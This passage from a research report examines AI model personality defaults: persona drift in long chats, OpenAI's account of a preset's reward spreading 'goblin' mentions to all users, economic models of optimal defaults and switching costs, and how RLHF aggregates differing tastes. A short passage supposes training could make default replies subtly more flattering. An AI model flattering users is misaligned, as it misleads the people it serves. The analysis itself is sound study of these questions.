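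The data would have to follow the same people for months. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes one candidate, InVivoGPT, which holds about 825,000 conversation turns from 300 people over three years. Participants needed at least 100 past conversations, so it leaves out light users, who may be the most likely to keep a default. WildChat would need heavy cleaning first. In a later, larger release, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39 per cent of conversations began with the same long block of text as at least 99 others, many of them prompts for an image generator.

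An AI company could get a much better answer by randomly giving new users a warm or a cool default, then comparing how warm the replies each group receives are three months later. If the replies were equally warm, users would have undone the default by asking for what they wanted. If most of the original difference remained, the ease of asking would have had little practical effect.

### Whether a requested style lasts

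Users who ask for a different style may find that it doesn't last. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how long a requested style lasts in a long conversation. They had DeepSeek-V3 write the user's side of 100 conversations, each with 100 messages. The conversations were split equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health.

The researchers then fed these messages to DeepSeek-V3 itself, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model went through every conversation three times: once with no added instructions, which gave the default, once with system prompt instructions to be sarcastic and mildly mocking while still giving sound advice, and once with system prompt instructions to be "cold, distant, and non-empathetic", with a formal, machine-like manner. This produced 90,000 replies.

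Another copy of DeepSeek-V3 scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For the cold style, the relevant ones were empathic language and how human the assistant seemed. The researchers measured the distance from default as

*D* = |score of the cold reply − score of the default reply|,

where both replies answer the same message from the same point in the script, and averaged it over the two qualities. If the default reply scores 5 for empathy and the cold one scores 2, the distance on empathy is 3. For the sarcastic style, they used harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness instead. A shrinking distance means that the model is returning to its default.

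| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |

All three models adopted the requested style at first, then moved back towards their defaults. Reani and colleagues call the erosion of the cold style "affective default lock-in", which is a strong term given that most of the requested coldness remained at the end. DeepSeek lost 28 per cent of its early distance, GPT-4o-mini 19 per cent and Gemini 15 per cent. Sarcasm faded much more than coldness in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but barely faded in Gemini. How much a style fades over a long conversation therefore depends on the model and the style.

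Some of the convergence also came from the default replies becoming cooler. Over 100 turns, DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on both qualities, while their fitted distance from the default fell by 1.15, so cooler default replies must account for most of the remainder. The same arithmetic suggests that the cold replies' growing warmth explains roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the change in the other two models.

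The return to default was stronger where the stakes were higher, except in finance. Across finance, medicine and mental health together, the cold style's distance shrank about twice as fast as it did in entertainment. When the researchers separated the subjects, the distance fell by 0.61 points in finance, 0.92 in medicine and 1.29 in mental health, compared with 0.60 in entertainment.

Reani and colleagues suspect that training pushes models most strongly towards warmth where companies see the most risk. The users' messages could also be responsible, since people describing distress invite more sympathy than people asking about bonds. Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like conversations move models away from their usual assistant persona. This seemingly opposite result is compatible with that of Reani and colleagues, because they compared each cold reply with the default reply at the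 same turn, and the default reply may have drifted as well.

The study has serious limits. Its users were scripts that could not react, whereas a real person who noticed the assistant becoming friendlier could repeat the instruction. The judge was the same model that wrote the scripts and supplied a third of the replies. Its empathy scores correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.97, but its scores for how human the assistant seemed correlated at only 0.54 and were off by an average of 2 points on a 7-point scale. Half of the cold style's distance comes from that weaker measure. The three models were also well behind the best available when the researchers ran them in April 2026.

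WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, according to Jin and colleagues, so few users will reach a hundredth message. Those who do may include people who talk to an assistant for company or to get through a bad night, and the requested distance eroded fastest in conversations about mental health.

Drift can begin earlier than that. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed cause was that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text the model processes as the conversation grows, so it influences each new reply less. This would also explain why an instruction typed once at the start of a chat loses its effect.

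In her launch post for GPT-5.1, OpenAI's Simo conceded that custom instructions had not always worked and that a personality the user had defined sometimes "drifted as the conversation went on". With GPT-5.1, she wrote, instructions would "stick across multiple turns". Simo gives no test results and doesn't say how many turns she means. Reani and colleagues tested no model from the GPT-5 series, so their findings don't contradict her. Running their scripts on a current ChatGPT model, with the cold style written as a custom instruction instead of a system prompt, would test her claim.

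Evidence on newer models is mixed. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from ten organisations through very long coding sessions. Some drifted from the assistant persona almost at once, and one barely drifted. This is different from returning to a default personality, but it suggests that some companies have not solved the problem of keeping a model's manner steady.

Users who show their preferences without stating them may find it even harder to leave the default. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four simulated users dealt with a personal assistant over 99 sessions, set across four months. They had preferences about things like tone, the amount of explanation and when the assistant should ask permission, but revealed them only by reacting to what it did. Three of the four memory systems tested did no better than no memory. The fourth, which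 kept notes in files, chose the right behaviour more often but applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as carrying a work preference into personal matters. Even when the assistant had the correct preference available, it was still difficult to get it to override its default behaviour.

### The goblin case

A preset can also change the default for users who never chose that preset. OpenAI discovered this when its models began to mention goblins.

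After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in harmless metaphors, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed. Mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

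Nerdy's system prompt explained part of this. It told the model to be playful and "undercut pretension through playful use of language", though it didn't ask for goblins. The larger cause was an unintended effect of post-training. To teach a model a personality, OpenAI has it write many replies and uses an automatic score, called a reward, to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for replies with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

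The reward applied only to replies written with the Nerdy prompt, but training changed parameters that all the presets share. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that as they became more common in Nerdy replies, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt.

The habit also became harder to remove because OpenAI reuses some of a model's own replies as examples for later training. Once some of those examples mentioned goblins, the next round of training taught the model to mention goblins more often, and those replies could become examples too. When OpenAI searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

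OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it. The company resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress them.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not train a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblin mentions would disappear. The evidence for the spread is still strong, because the words became more common in parallel with and without the preset and persisted in a model that never had it. The training behind a preset can therefore affect every user. The table of layers near the start of the report lists a preset as affecting only the user who picks it, which is true only of the preset's system prompt.

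The mentions of goblins did little harm and were easy to count. A reward meant for the Friendly preset could in principle make default replies slightly more flattering in the same way, and OpenAI would find that harder to detect because it couldn't search for a single word.

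## Calculating the best single default when tastes differ

The best default depends on how many users will change it, so the missing figures on switching matter. To see why, suppose that warmth runs from 0 (curt) to 10 (effusive), each user has an ideal warmth *w*, and the company sets a single default *d*. A user who keeps the default has a loss of (*w* − *d*)², which is 1 when the default is one point from the user's ideal and 9 when it is three points away. Squaring the distance gives large mismatches much more weight than small ones.

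A user who switches gets exactly the warmth they want, but pays a switching cost *c* in time, effort and attention. Anyone who weighs the two correctly bears the smaller one:

loss = the lesser of (*w* − *d*)² and *c*.

The best default is the value of *d* that makes the total of these losses as small as possible.

### One hundred users

Take 100 hypothetical users. Sixty want a warmth of 2, twenty want 5 and twenty want 10.

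If nobody can switch, the best default is the mean, 4.2. Raising the default slightly helps each user above it and hurts each user below it, in proportion to their distance from it, so the total loss is lowest where the distances above and below add up to the same amount. At 4.2, the sixty users who want a cool personality are each 2.2 points away, which adds up to 132, and the distances for the other forty also add up to 132. The total loss is 976. No user wants 4.2, and the twenty who want 10 bear more than two-thirds of the loss.

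Now suppose everyone can switch at a loss of 9. Users switch when the default is more than three points from their ideal. The coolest and warmest groups are eight points apart, so no default will suit all three groups well enough to keep them from switching. The total loss is lowest when the warmest group switches, for a loss of 180, and the default is set to 2.75, the mean for the other eighty users. This reduces the total loss to 315.

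When the switching cost is 1, the company can set the default to 2, which is exactly what the majority wants. The other forty users then switch, for a total cost of only 40.

| Who can switch | Best default | Users who switch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.2 | 0 | 976 |
| Everyone, at a cost of 9 | 2.75 | 20 | 315 |
| Everyone, at a cost of 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| One in ten, at a cost of 1 | About 4.2 | 8 | 888 |

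In the last row, nine users in ten are passive. Switching is as easy as in the row above, but the best default returns to about 4.2. If a company looked only at how easy its settings menu was to use and left the default at 2, the total loss would be 1,318 instead of 888.

The best default changes well before nine in ten users are passive. In this example, it rises gradually from 2 to 2.3 as the passive share goes from zero to just under 10 per cent, then jumps to 4.7 at about 10 per cent. An active user can never lose more than the effort of switching, set here at 1, however badly the default suits them. A passive user who wants 10 and gets 2 loses 64. A few such users outweigh many active users who would each have to spend a moment in the settings.

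If 34 per cent of users are passive, as Allcott and colleagues estimated for search engines, the best default is 4.4. Choosing the default that suits the majority is therefore a good policy only if everyone else switches.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumption of squared loss. If the loss instead equals the distance, being eight points away is four times as bad as being two points away, not sixteen times. The best default if nobody switches is then the median, which is 2. Moving it up to 3 would put sixty users one point further from what they want and forty users one point closer. The total loss is 220 at a default of 2 and 264 at 4.2. Under this rule, the best default would stay at 2 even if the forty wanted a warmth of 100, because the other sixty are the majority.

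If no users change the settings, the choice between a cool default and a middling one depends on whether large mismatches are disproportionately bad. A company could test this by showing people replies at several distances from their preferred warmth and asking how much each one bothers them. If people don't notice a slightly gushing reply but close the app after a very gushing one, squared loss is the better approximation.

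### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

Companies rarely know their users' ideals, but they can count how many users change a setting. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, suggested using that count. They argued that employers and governments often cannot avoid influencing choices, and should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They said planners should compare the costs and benefits of each default where possible. Where that is too hard, they suggested picking what most people would choose if asked, making everybody choose, or picking the default with the fewest opt-outs. They reasoned that a low opt-out rate suggests people are satisfied enough to keep the default.

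They saw a problem with the first substitute, because the majority's choice may itself depend on the default it started with. Counting opt-outs also has problems, and the 100 users illustrate two of them.

When any user can switch at a loss of 9, every default from 2 to 5 produces the same number of opt-outs, because only the twenty warmest users leave. The rule therefore ranks these defaults equally. Yet the total loss is 315 at 2.75 and 720 at 5, where the sixty cool users accept a three-point mismatch because their loss from switching would be just as large. Goldin and Reck point out that, in general, the rule doesn't account for how well a default suits the people who would stay whichever default is chosen.

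Passive users cause a worse error. If 90 of the 100 users are passive, 4 users switch away from a default of 2 and 8 switch away from a default of 4.2. A company that tested both and kept the one with fewer switches would choose 2, even though its total loss is much larger. Only the ten active users would influence that choice, and they need a good default least because they can change the setting themselves.

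The rule of minimising opt-outs does better in pension plans. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, fitted several explanations of default effects to employees' savings choices and found that the rule did little harm even where it was not the best policy. Goldin and Reck prove that it gives the best default when several conditions hold. Tastes must be symmetrical around a single peak, and a default that misses someone's taste by a given amount must be equally bad for them in either direction. People who find switching hard must not differ in taste from those who find it easy, and their reluctance to switch must mostly reflect real effort or inconvenience. The 100 users fail the symmetry condition, since most are at the cool end, with a long tail towards warmth.

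The condition about who finds switching hard could easily fail to hold for an assistant's users. People who are comfortable using a settings menu may want terser replies than people who aren't. If so, opt-outs would mostly reflect the preferences of people who find switching easy.

### Putting it off

In the model so far, a user decides once. Real users can switch at any time and may keep putting it off. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) worked out the best default for people who behave this way.

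Their model concerns pension contributions, but the same structure applies to AI defaults. For anyone still on the default, the effort of switching varies at random from one period to the next, since some days are busier than others. In each period, they either switch to their ideal for good or wait and bear a loss *L*, which grows with the square of the distance between the default and their ideal. Waiting can be sensible because switching may be easier later. But people whose *β*, the weight they give the future, is below 1 wait too long. The planner ignores *β* and counts all losses in full.

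If *P* is the chance that a person switches in any given period, their expected total loss is

average cost when they switch + *L* × (1 − *P*)/*P*,

where (1 − *P*)/*P* is the average number of periods they wait. People with a larger *L* lose more in each period but wait for fewer periods, so it isn't obvious who loses most.

Suppose *β* = 0.5 and switching costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.75, a range Carroll and colleagues use in their illustrations. Someone who loses 0.10 per period under the default has a 17 per cent chance of switching in each period, and loses 0.90 in total, including the cost of switching. Someone who loses 0.69 per period has a 50 per cent chance and loses 1.31 in total. Someone who loses 2.5 per period switches immediately and loses 1.00, the average switching cost. The second person does worst because their losses add up while they put off switching. They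 would be better off if the company made them choose at the start, or if the default suited them so badly that they switched immediately.

Carroll and colleagues found that, when people procrastinate at all, the best policy is always one of three. A central default sits in the middle of the range of tastes. An offset default, such as the usual American pension default of saving nothing, sits towards one end, where it suits some people and is so wrong for those at the other end that they opt out at once. Active choice has no default and requires everyone to choose.

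| Tendency to put off switching | Tastes similar | Tastes very different |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Central default | Offset default |
| Moderate | Central default | Active choice |
| Severe | Active choice | Active choice |

The offset default contradicts the rule of minimising opt-outs, because it is meant to make some people opt out quickly. For example, an assistant's maker might ship a plain, rather cool assistant instead of a moderately warm one. Users who want a lot of warmth would dislike the cool assistant enough to change the setting on the first day, whereas a moderately warm one might leave them mildly dissatisfied for a year.

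That works only if dissatisfied users know they can change it. Mathematically, active choice is equivalent to a default so unattractive that everyone leaves it immediately, such as an assistant that answers every question as a pirate. In practice, passive users would be stuck with that default. Bernheim and colleagues raised this objection to charging people for staying with a default, and Goldin and Reck answer that the objection does not apply to a design that removes the default.

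It therefore matters whether users are procrastinating or not thinking about the setting. Carroll and colleagues found some evidence against the second explanation in pensions. Researchers had posted a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees of one company who had not joined its plan. Within four months, 3.3 per cent of those who answered, and so had been reminded of the plan, joined it, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who did not answer. Answering a survey is a weak prompt, and only 123 people did so, but if forgetfulness were the main obstacle, those who answered should have joined more often. The result may not carry over to assistants, because people who have never heard of a setting can't be putting off changing it.

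The model also assumes that people know their own ideal better than the planner does, and that they don't take the default as advice. Carroll and colleagues thought this was reasonable for decisions about how much to save but wrong for decisions about which funds to buy, where ordinary savers often choose badly. An assistant's manner seems closer to the savings rate, since nobody at OpenAI can know better than a user whether jokes annoy that user. The comparison is weaker for someone who has only used assistants with one manner, and tastes can change with exposure.

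### Whether reluctance to switch is a real cost

A user who stays with a default three points from their ideal behaves as though their switching cost were at least 9. The real cost may be lower, since they may dread a tedious search through menus that would take only twenty seconds. Economists can make almost any inertia look rational by assuming a large enough switching cost, and Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, note that such a cost may be a genuine loss or only a modeling device. Whether the loss is genuine can reverse the choice of default.

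If the 100 users all act as though switching means a loss of 9 when the real loss is 1, they behave as before. With a default of 2.75, the cool and middle groups still keep the default and the warmest group still switches. But the total loss is now 155 instead of 315, since the twenty who switch lose only 1 each. Most of the remaining loss falls on the twenty users in the middle group, who want 5 and get 2.75. They lose 101 in total by avoiding the effort of switching, which would have been a total loss of only 20.

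Lowering the default to 1.9 solves this. The middle group is now 3.1 points away, just far enough to make its members switch, so they end up better off even though the default suits them less. The warmest group also switches, and the cool majority is only 0.1 points from its ideal. The total loss is 40.6.

Requiring all 100 users to choose would give a loss of 100, which is better than 2.75 but worse than 1.9. It is worse than 1.9 because the sixty users who prefer a cool assistant would have to go through the settings for almost no benefit.

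If switching really did cost 9, the lower default would be a mistake. The total cost would be 361 with a default of 1.9, 315 with a default of 2.75, and 900 if everyone had to choose. The two defaults are equally good if the real cost of switching is about 6.7. Users would behave the same way in each case, so a company can't tell from usage data alone which default is better.

Goldin and Reck build their theory around this distinction. They call the cost implied by behaviour the "as-if" cost and write *π* for the share of it that is real. Each explanation of default effects implies a different *π*. If people stay because choosing takes mental effort, *π* is 1. If they stay because they favour the present and know it, *π* equals *β*. If it never occurs to them to switch, *π* is 0, since no cost is holding them back. Their main result is that making everybody choose is the best policy when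 *π* is low enough and the worst when it is high enough.

The threshold can be low. In a simulation with squared losses and bell-shaped tastes, active choice was best only when *π* was below about 0.2. Goldin and Reck then used contribution records from an American employer, whose staff on average acted as though leaving the pension default would cost them 5 per cent of a year's salary, or about $2,000 for someone on the median wage. Avoiding a form isn't worth $2,000, so much of that figure is presumably a mistake. Active choice was best if the real cost was less than 8 per cent of the figure, or about $160. Above that, the best default was a contribution of 6 per cent of pay, the most the employer would match.

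Using similar data, Bernheim and colleagues had found that the best default hardly changed from one explanation of inertia to another, which suggested that employers could set it without knowing which explanation was right. Goldin and Reck agree for cases where the employer has to set an ordinary default. But they find that when the employer can also require employees to choose, the best policy depends heavily on the explanation.

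### How much exaggeration is too much

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, show that a version of minimising opt-outs is approximately right when switching costs are small, unless people exaggerate those costs more than threefold.

Suppose tastes are spread smoothly, and people stay whenever their loss from the default is below the as-if cost. Losses among those who stay then range from zero, for someone whose ideal matches the default, to the full as-if cost, for someone on the verge of leaving. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance from the default, most of these losses are well below the maximum, and they average exactly one-third of it. Each person who stays therefore saves the real switching cost and loses, on average, a third of the as-if cost. If the as-if cost is less than three times the real one, staying does more good than harm, and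 the company should want as many people as possible to stay. Above that threshold, it should want people to leave.

In the example, users act as though the burden of switching were 9 when it is 1. If tastes were spread smoothly, the average person who kept the default would lose 3 to avoid a burden of 1, so a default that more people kept would do more harm.

The full rule gives each person who stays a weight:

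*η* × (1 − 1/(3*β*)),

where *η* is that person's real switching cost relative to the average and 1/*β* is how many times over they exaggerate it. The best default maximises the weighted number of people who stay. People who find switching really hard count for more, and people who exaggerate more than threefold have a negative weight, so the company should try to dislodge them. If tastes are unrelated to either quantity, and a mismatch of a given size hurts equally everywhere on the scale, the rule reduces to something simple. With little exaggeration, the best default is the most common taste.

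This changes when many people share exactly the same ideal. If the default is set at such a cluster, then as switching costs shrink, the people who keep it are increasingly those it suits perfectly. They have nothing to gain by switching, however much they exaggerate the cost, so the company should always want them to stay. The best default is then one of the clusters, normally the largest. The 100 users are all in clusters, and at a cost of 1 the best default is 2, where the largest cluster is. At an as-if cost of 9, a default of 2 would also keep the middle group from switching, which is why moving it slightly to 1.9 helps so much.

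For an assistant, the exaggeration could well be more than threefold, since asking for a different personality takes seconds, while an irritating manner may affect hundreds of replies. However, some of the effort is real and harder to see, such as working out what one wants. Goldin and Reck suggest estimating how much of the apparent effort is real from what people would pay to avoid similar chores, or from how people feel after switching. An assistant's maker could do something like the second by asking users who had changed the personality how much trouble it was, though this would miss the people who found it most daunting.

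Passive users also complicate the remedy. They in effect exaggerate the switching cost most, because no mismatch will make them switch, so a default designed to make them switch only leaves them worse off. If 34 of the 100 users are passive and the rest act as though the switching cost is 9 when it is 1, the total loss is 539 at a default of 1.9 and 506 at 2.75. The lower default is worse in this case, although it was far better when all users were paying attention.

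A second kind of mistake weakens the case for pushing people to leave the default. Goldin and Reck point out that people who do choose may choose badly, as savers do when they save less than they will need. A user might likewise pick more praise than is good for them. Pushing people to choose helps only if they are wrong about how much trouble switching is and mostly right about what they want.

### Where personality does not fit the model

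Bernheim and Mueller Gastell give two examples of choices that fit the basic theory: the brightness of a new television and the amount of dressing a restaurant puts on a salad. In both, the options lie on a single scale, the customer can freely adjust the level, and nobody else has much reason to care. A warmth slider is somewhat like a brightness control, but an assistant's personality differs from a television picture in several ways.

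Personality has more than one dimension. A user may want warmth without praise, or bluntness with jokes. If each user's loss is the squared distance between the default and what they want, and nobody switches, the best default is still the average of each trait taken separately, but the resulting combination may please nobody. If half the users want long, gentle explanations and the other half want short, blunt ones, averaging produces medium-length, slightly blunt replies. Squared loss also assumes that a default halfway to what someone wants is better than one far from it. That may be false for humour, since someone who likes jokes and someone who hates them could both dislike a half-hearted one. Goldin and Reck's method of comparing two defaults doesn't depend on a single scale, so a company could still use it to compare whole personalities, but it would need to know how much each group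 of users liked each one.

Carroll and colleagues assume that a person's ideal stays the same over time, which is a simplification even for savings. What someone wants from an assistant can change within an afternoon, as when a person who wanted terse help with a spreadsheet asks about a parent's diagnosis. A default that adapts to context can serve both requests, but the company must then choose a rule for adapting, and users may disagree about that rule as much as they do about warmth.

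In the model, a user who leaves the default gets exactly their ideal, *w*, but Reani and colleagues found that requested styles can fade. Suppose a user wants 10, the default is 2, and a quarter of the distance between them is lost. The user gets 8 and bears a loss of 4 on top of the switching cost. If the switching cost is 1, the total loss from leaving is 5 instead of 1, which gives the company more reason to consider the minority when it sets the default.

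Finally, the model includes only the user's own loss. An assistant that warmly takes a user's side in a quarrel may harm the other person. If each extra point of warmth did 1 unit of harm to someone else for every user, and nobody switched, the best default would fall from 4.2 to 3.7.

When users can switch, a company that lowers the default warmth to protect other people may make its assistant warmer overall. Suppose again that the 100 users act as though switching costs 9. At a default of 2.1, the cool and middle groups both keep the default, and users receive an average warmth of 3.7. At 1.9, the middle group switches to 5, and the average rises to 4.1.

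## How companies learn what users want

To calculate the best default, a company needs to know how much warmth its users want and how much a mismatch bothers them. Few users say either, so companies estimate both from ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage figures.

### How much tastes differ

Early public datasets of people's reactions to chatbots recorded little about who was reacting. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant chose a subject, read replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

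The models' rankings depended on who was rating them and what the conversations were about. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones. In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time.

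PRISM is weaker evidence about manner, because the models also differed in what they knew and what they refused to discuss. Participants gave lower scores to replies with disclaimers about being an AI without personal opinions, and even lower scores to refusals, but wording, length and formatting together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Before the conversations, participants also rated how much various qualities mattered to them, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

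Newer studies have looked directly at how users want an assistant to behave and found that it depends heavily on the task. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people sliders for eight of a chatbot's traits and asked them to discuss a looming deadline, a nightmare and a badly functioning team with it. Participants wanted the chatbot to be engaged, helpful and decent throughout, but changed their other settings with the task. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), a sociable, proactive assistant did best at planning a trip, while an unobtrusive one did best at comparing phones. *SENSE-7* (2025) found that how much empathy people wanted depended on the topic.

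Li and colleagues reviewed older research on preferences such as tone and length. In most of those studies, the better setting depended on the task, the circumstances or what the user already knew. In one experiment with customer-service chatbots, an informal style felt warmer but did not raise overall ratings. Ratings rose when the style matched how people expected a company to address them.

The evidence on culture is mixed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making a chatbot more humanlike affected engagement and trust differently around the world. But *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant difference across four countries in how people reacted when a chatbot behaved like a companion. Baseline ratings did differ substantially, with Nigerian participants finding chatbots more likeable in general than Americans did. A company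 that saw only the higher Nigerian scores for a warm assistant might wrongly conclude that Nigerians wanted more warmth.

### Whether people like what they are used to

If tastes differ, matching the assistant's personality to the user's seems an obvious improvement. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested such matching on 1,000 people in Britain. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, then spent a few minutes discussing a contested proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

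Introverts found the extroverted model as competent, trustworthy and satisfying as extroverts did, but were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted model. These results are surprising because people generally like others who resemble them. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a model as reserved as they were.

They offer two explanations for the extroverted model's even appeal. Extroversion may suit nearly everyone, or people may like it because they are used to it, since most assistants are extroverted and many users have never dealt with any other kind.

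The ratings are a good reason to make an extroverted personality the default if extroversion suits everyone. But users may have preferred the extroverted model because it was familiar, in which case the ratings partly reflect what companies have already shipped. If the first popular assistants had been reserved, the same experiment might have favoured a reserved model, and companies following users' preferences would have made more reserved assistants.

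The 100 users from the last section show how this could mislead a careful company. Their ideal warmth averages 4.2, which is the best default if nobody switches. Suppose that after a few months with any default, each user's ideal moves halfway towards it. A company that ships a warmth of 8 and then surveys its users will find an average ideal of 6.1. If it lowers the default to 6.1, the next survey will give 6.1 again, and the company will think it has found the right answer. A rival that started at 2 with identical users would settle on 3.1 and be equally sure that it was right.

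Eder and colleagues could not test for familiarity, because each participant used the model only once. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one designed to build a relationship with users by joking, confiding in them and claiming to have had life experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday.

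After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell by about 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by about 0.19 for the others. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

So tastes do change with exposure, but familiarity alone can't explain how, because people came to like the cooler versions more and the warmer versions less. A rating from a first meeting therefore exaggerates how much people will like a warm assistant later, and companies collect most of the preferences they train on in first meetings. Still, the warmer versions were ahead after four weeks, and moderately warm ones did best, so the result doesn't support choosing the coldest default.

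### How preferences enter training

Much of the preference data used in post-training consists of comparisons. A rater, usually a paid annotator, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score *r*, normally on the assumption that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

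Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. A reply wins half the time against one with an equal score, 73 per cent of the time with a one-point lead, and 95 per cent of the time with a three-point lead. The company then trains the assistant to give high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started with. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

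A standard reward model gives a reply the same score no matter who reads it, so it treats disagreement between people as indecision in one typical person. If 73 per cent of raters choose the cooler of two replies, that reply gets a one-point lead, whether every rater slightly prefers it or 73 per cent want it and the rest strongly dislike it.

Companies also learn from people using the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. It then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and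 how they use the product.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a company can set its assistant's warmth to 2, 5 or 10, and shows all 100 users every pair of levels. Sixty users want 2, twenty want 5 and twenty want 10, and each picks the level closer to their ideal.

| Style | Votes against 2 | Votes against 5 | Votes against 10 | Borda count | Total loss if nobody switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
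| 2 | – | 60 | 80 | 140 | 1,460 |
| 5 | 40 | – | 80 | 120 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | – | 40 | 4,340 |

The Borda count, a voting rule, adds up the votes each option wins against all the others. Style 2 wins the count and beats both rivals head to head, but style 5 has the smallest total loss. Moving from style 5 to style 2 lowers the loss of each of the sixty cool users by 9, but raises the loss of each of the twenty warmest users from 25 to 64. The count doesn't reflect the size of these changes because each user has one vote in each comparison.

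Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ordinary preference learning produces a reward model that ranks replies exactly as this vote, the Borda count, does. A reward model trained on the 100 users' choices would favour style 2.

One example is a chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

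A better algorithm can't solve this with the same data. If loss equalled the distance from a user's ideal instead of its square, style 2 would be best, as in the last section. But every user would make the same choices under either rule, so we can't tell from the votes which rule is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The inferred ranking is correct when disagreement is like random noise, unrelated from one option to the next. Tastes in warmth are related across options, since someone who loves gushing replies will predictably dislike curt ones.

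The winner also depends on which options the company tests. If it adds styles with a warmth of 6 and 7, style 5 beats style 2 in the Borda count by 280 to 260, though nobody's tastes have changed. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original three-way contest, if the twenty users who want 5 pretended to prefer 10 to 2, they would cut style 2's count to 120, tying it with style 5.

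Giving strong feelings more weight has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A user who is furious whenever the assistant disagrees, for example, would also get more weight.

The 100 users always pick the style closer to their ideal, whereas real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information. Someone who barely cares will choose almost at random, while someone who cares a great deal will nearly always choose the same way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this helps. They let each reply be worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and write *β* for how reliably people choose the reply that is worth more to them. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average value that any policy could give users divided by the average value that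 the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*),

which is about 2.5 when *β* is 5.

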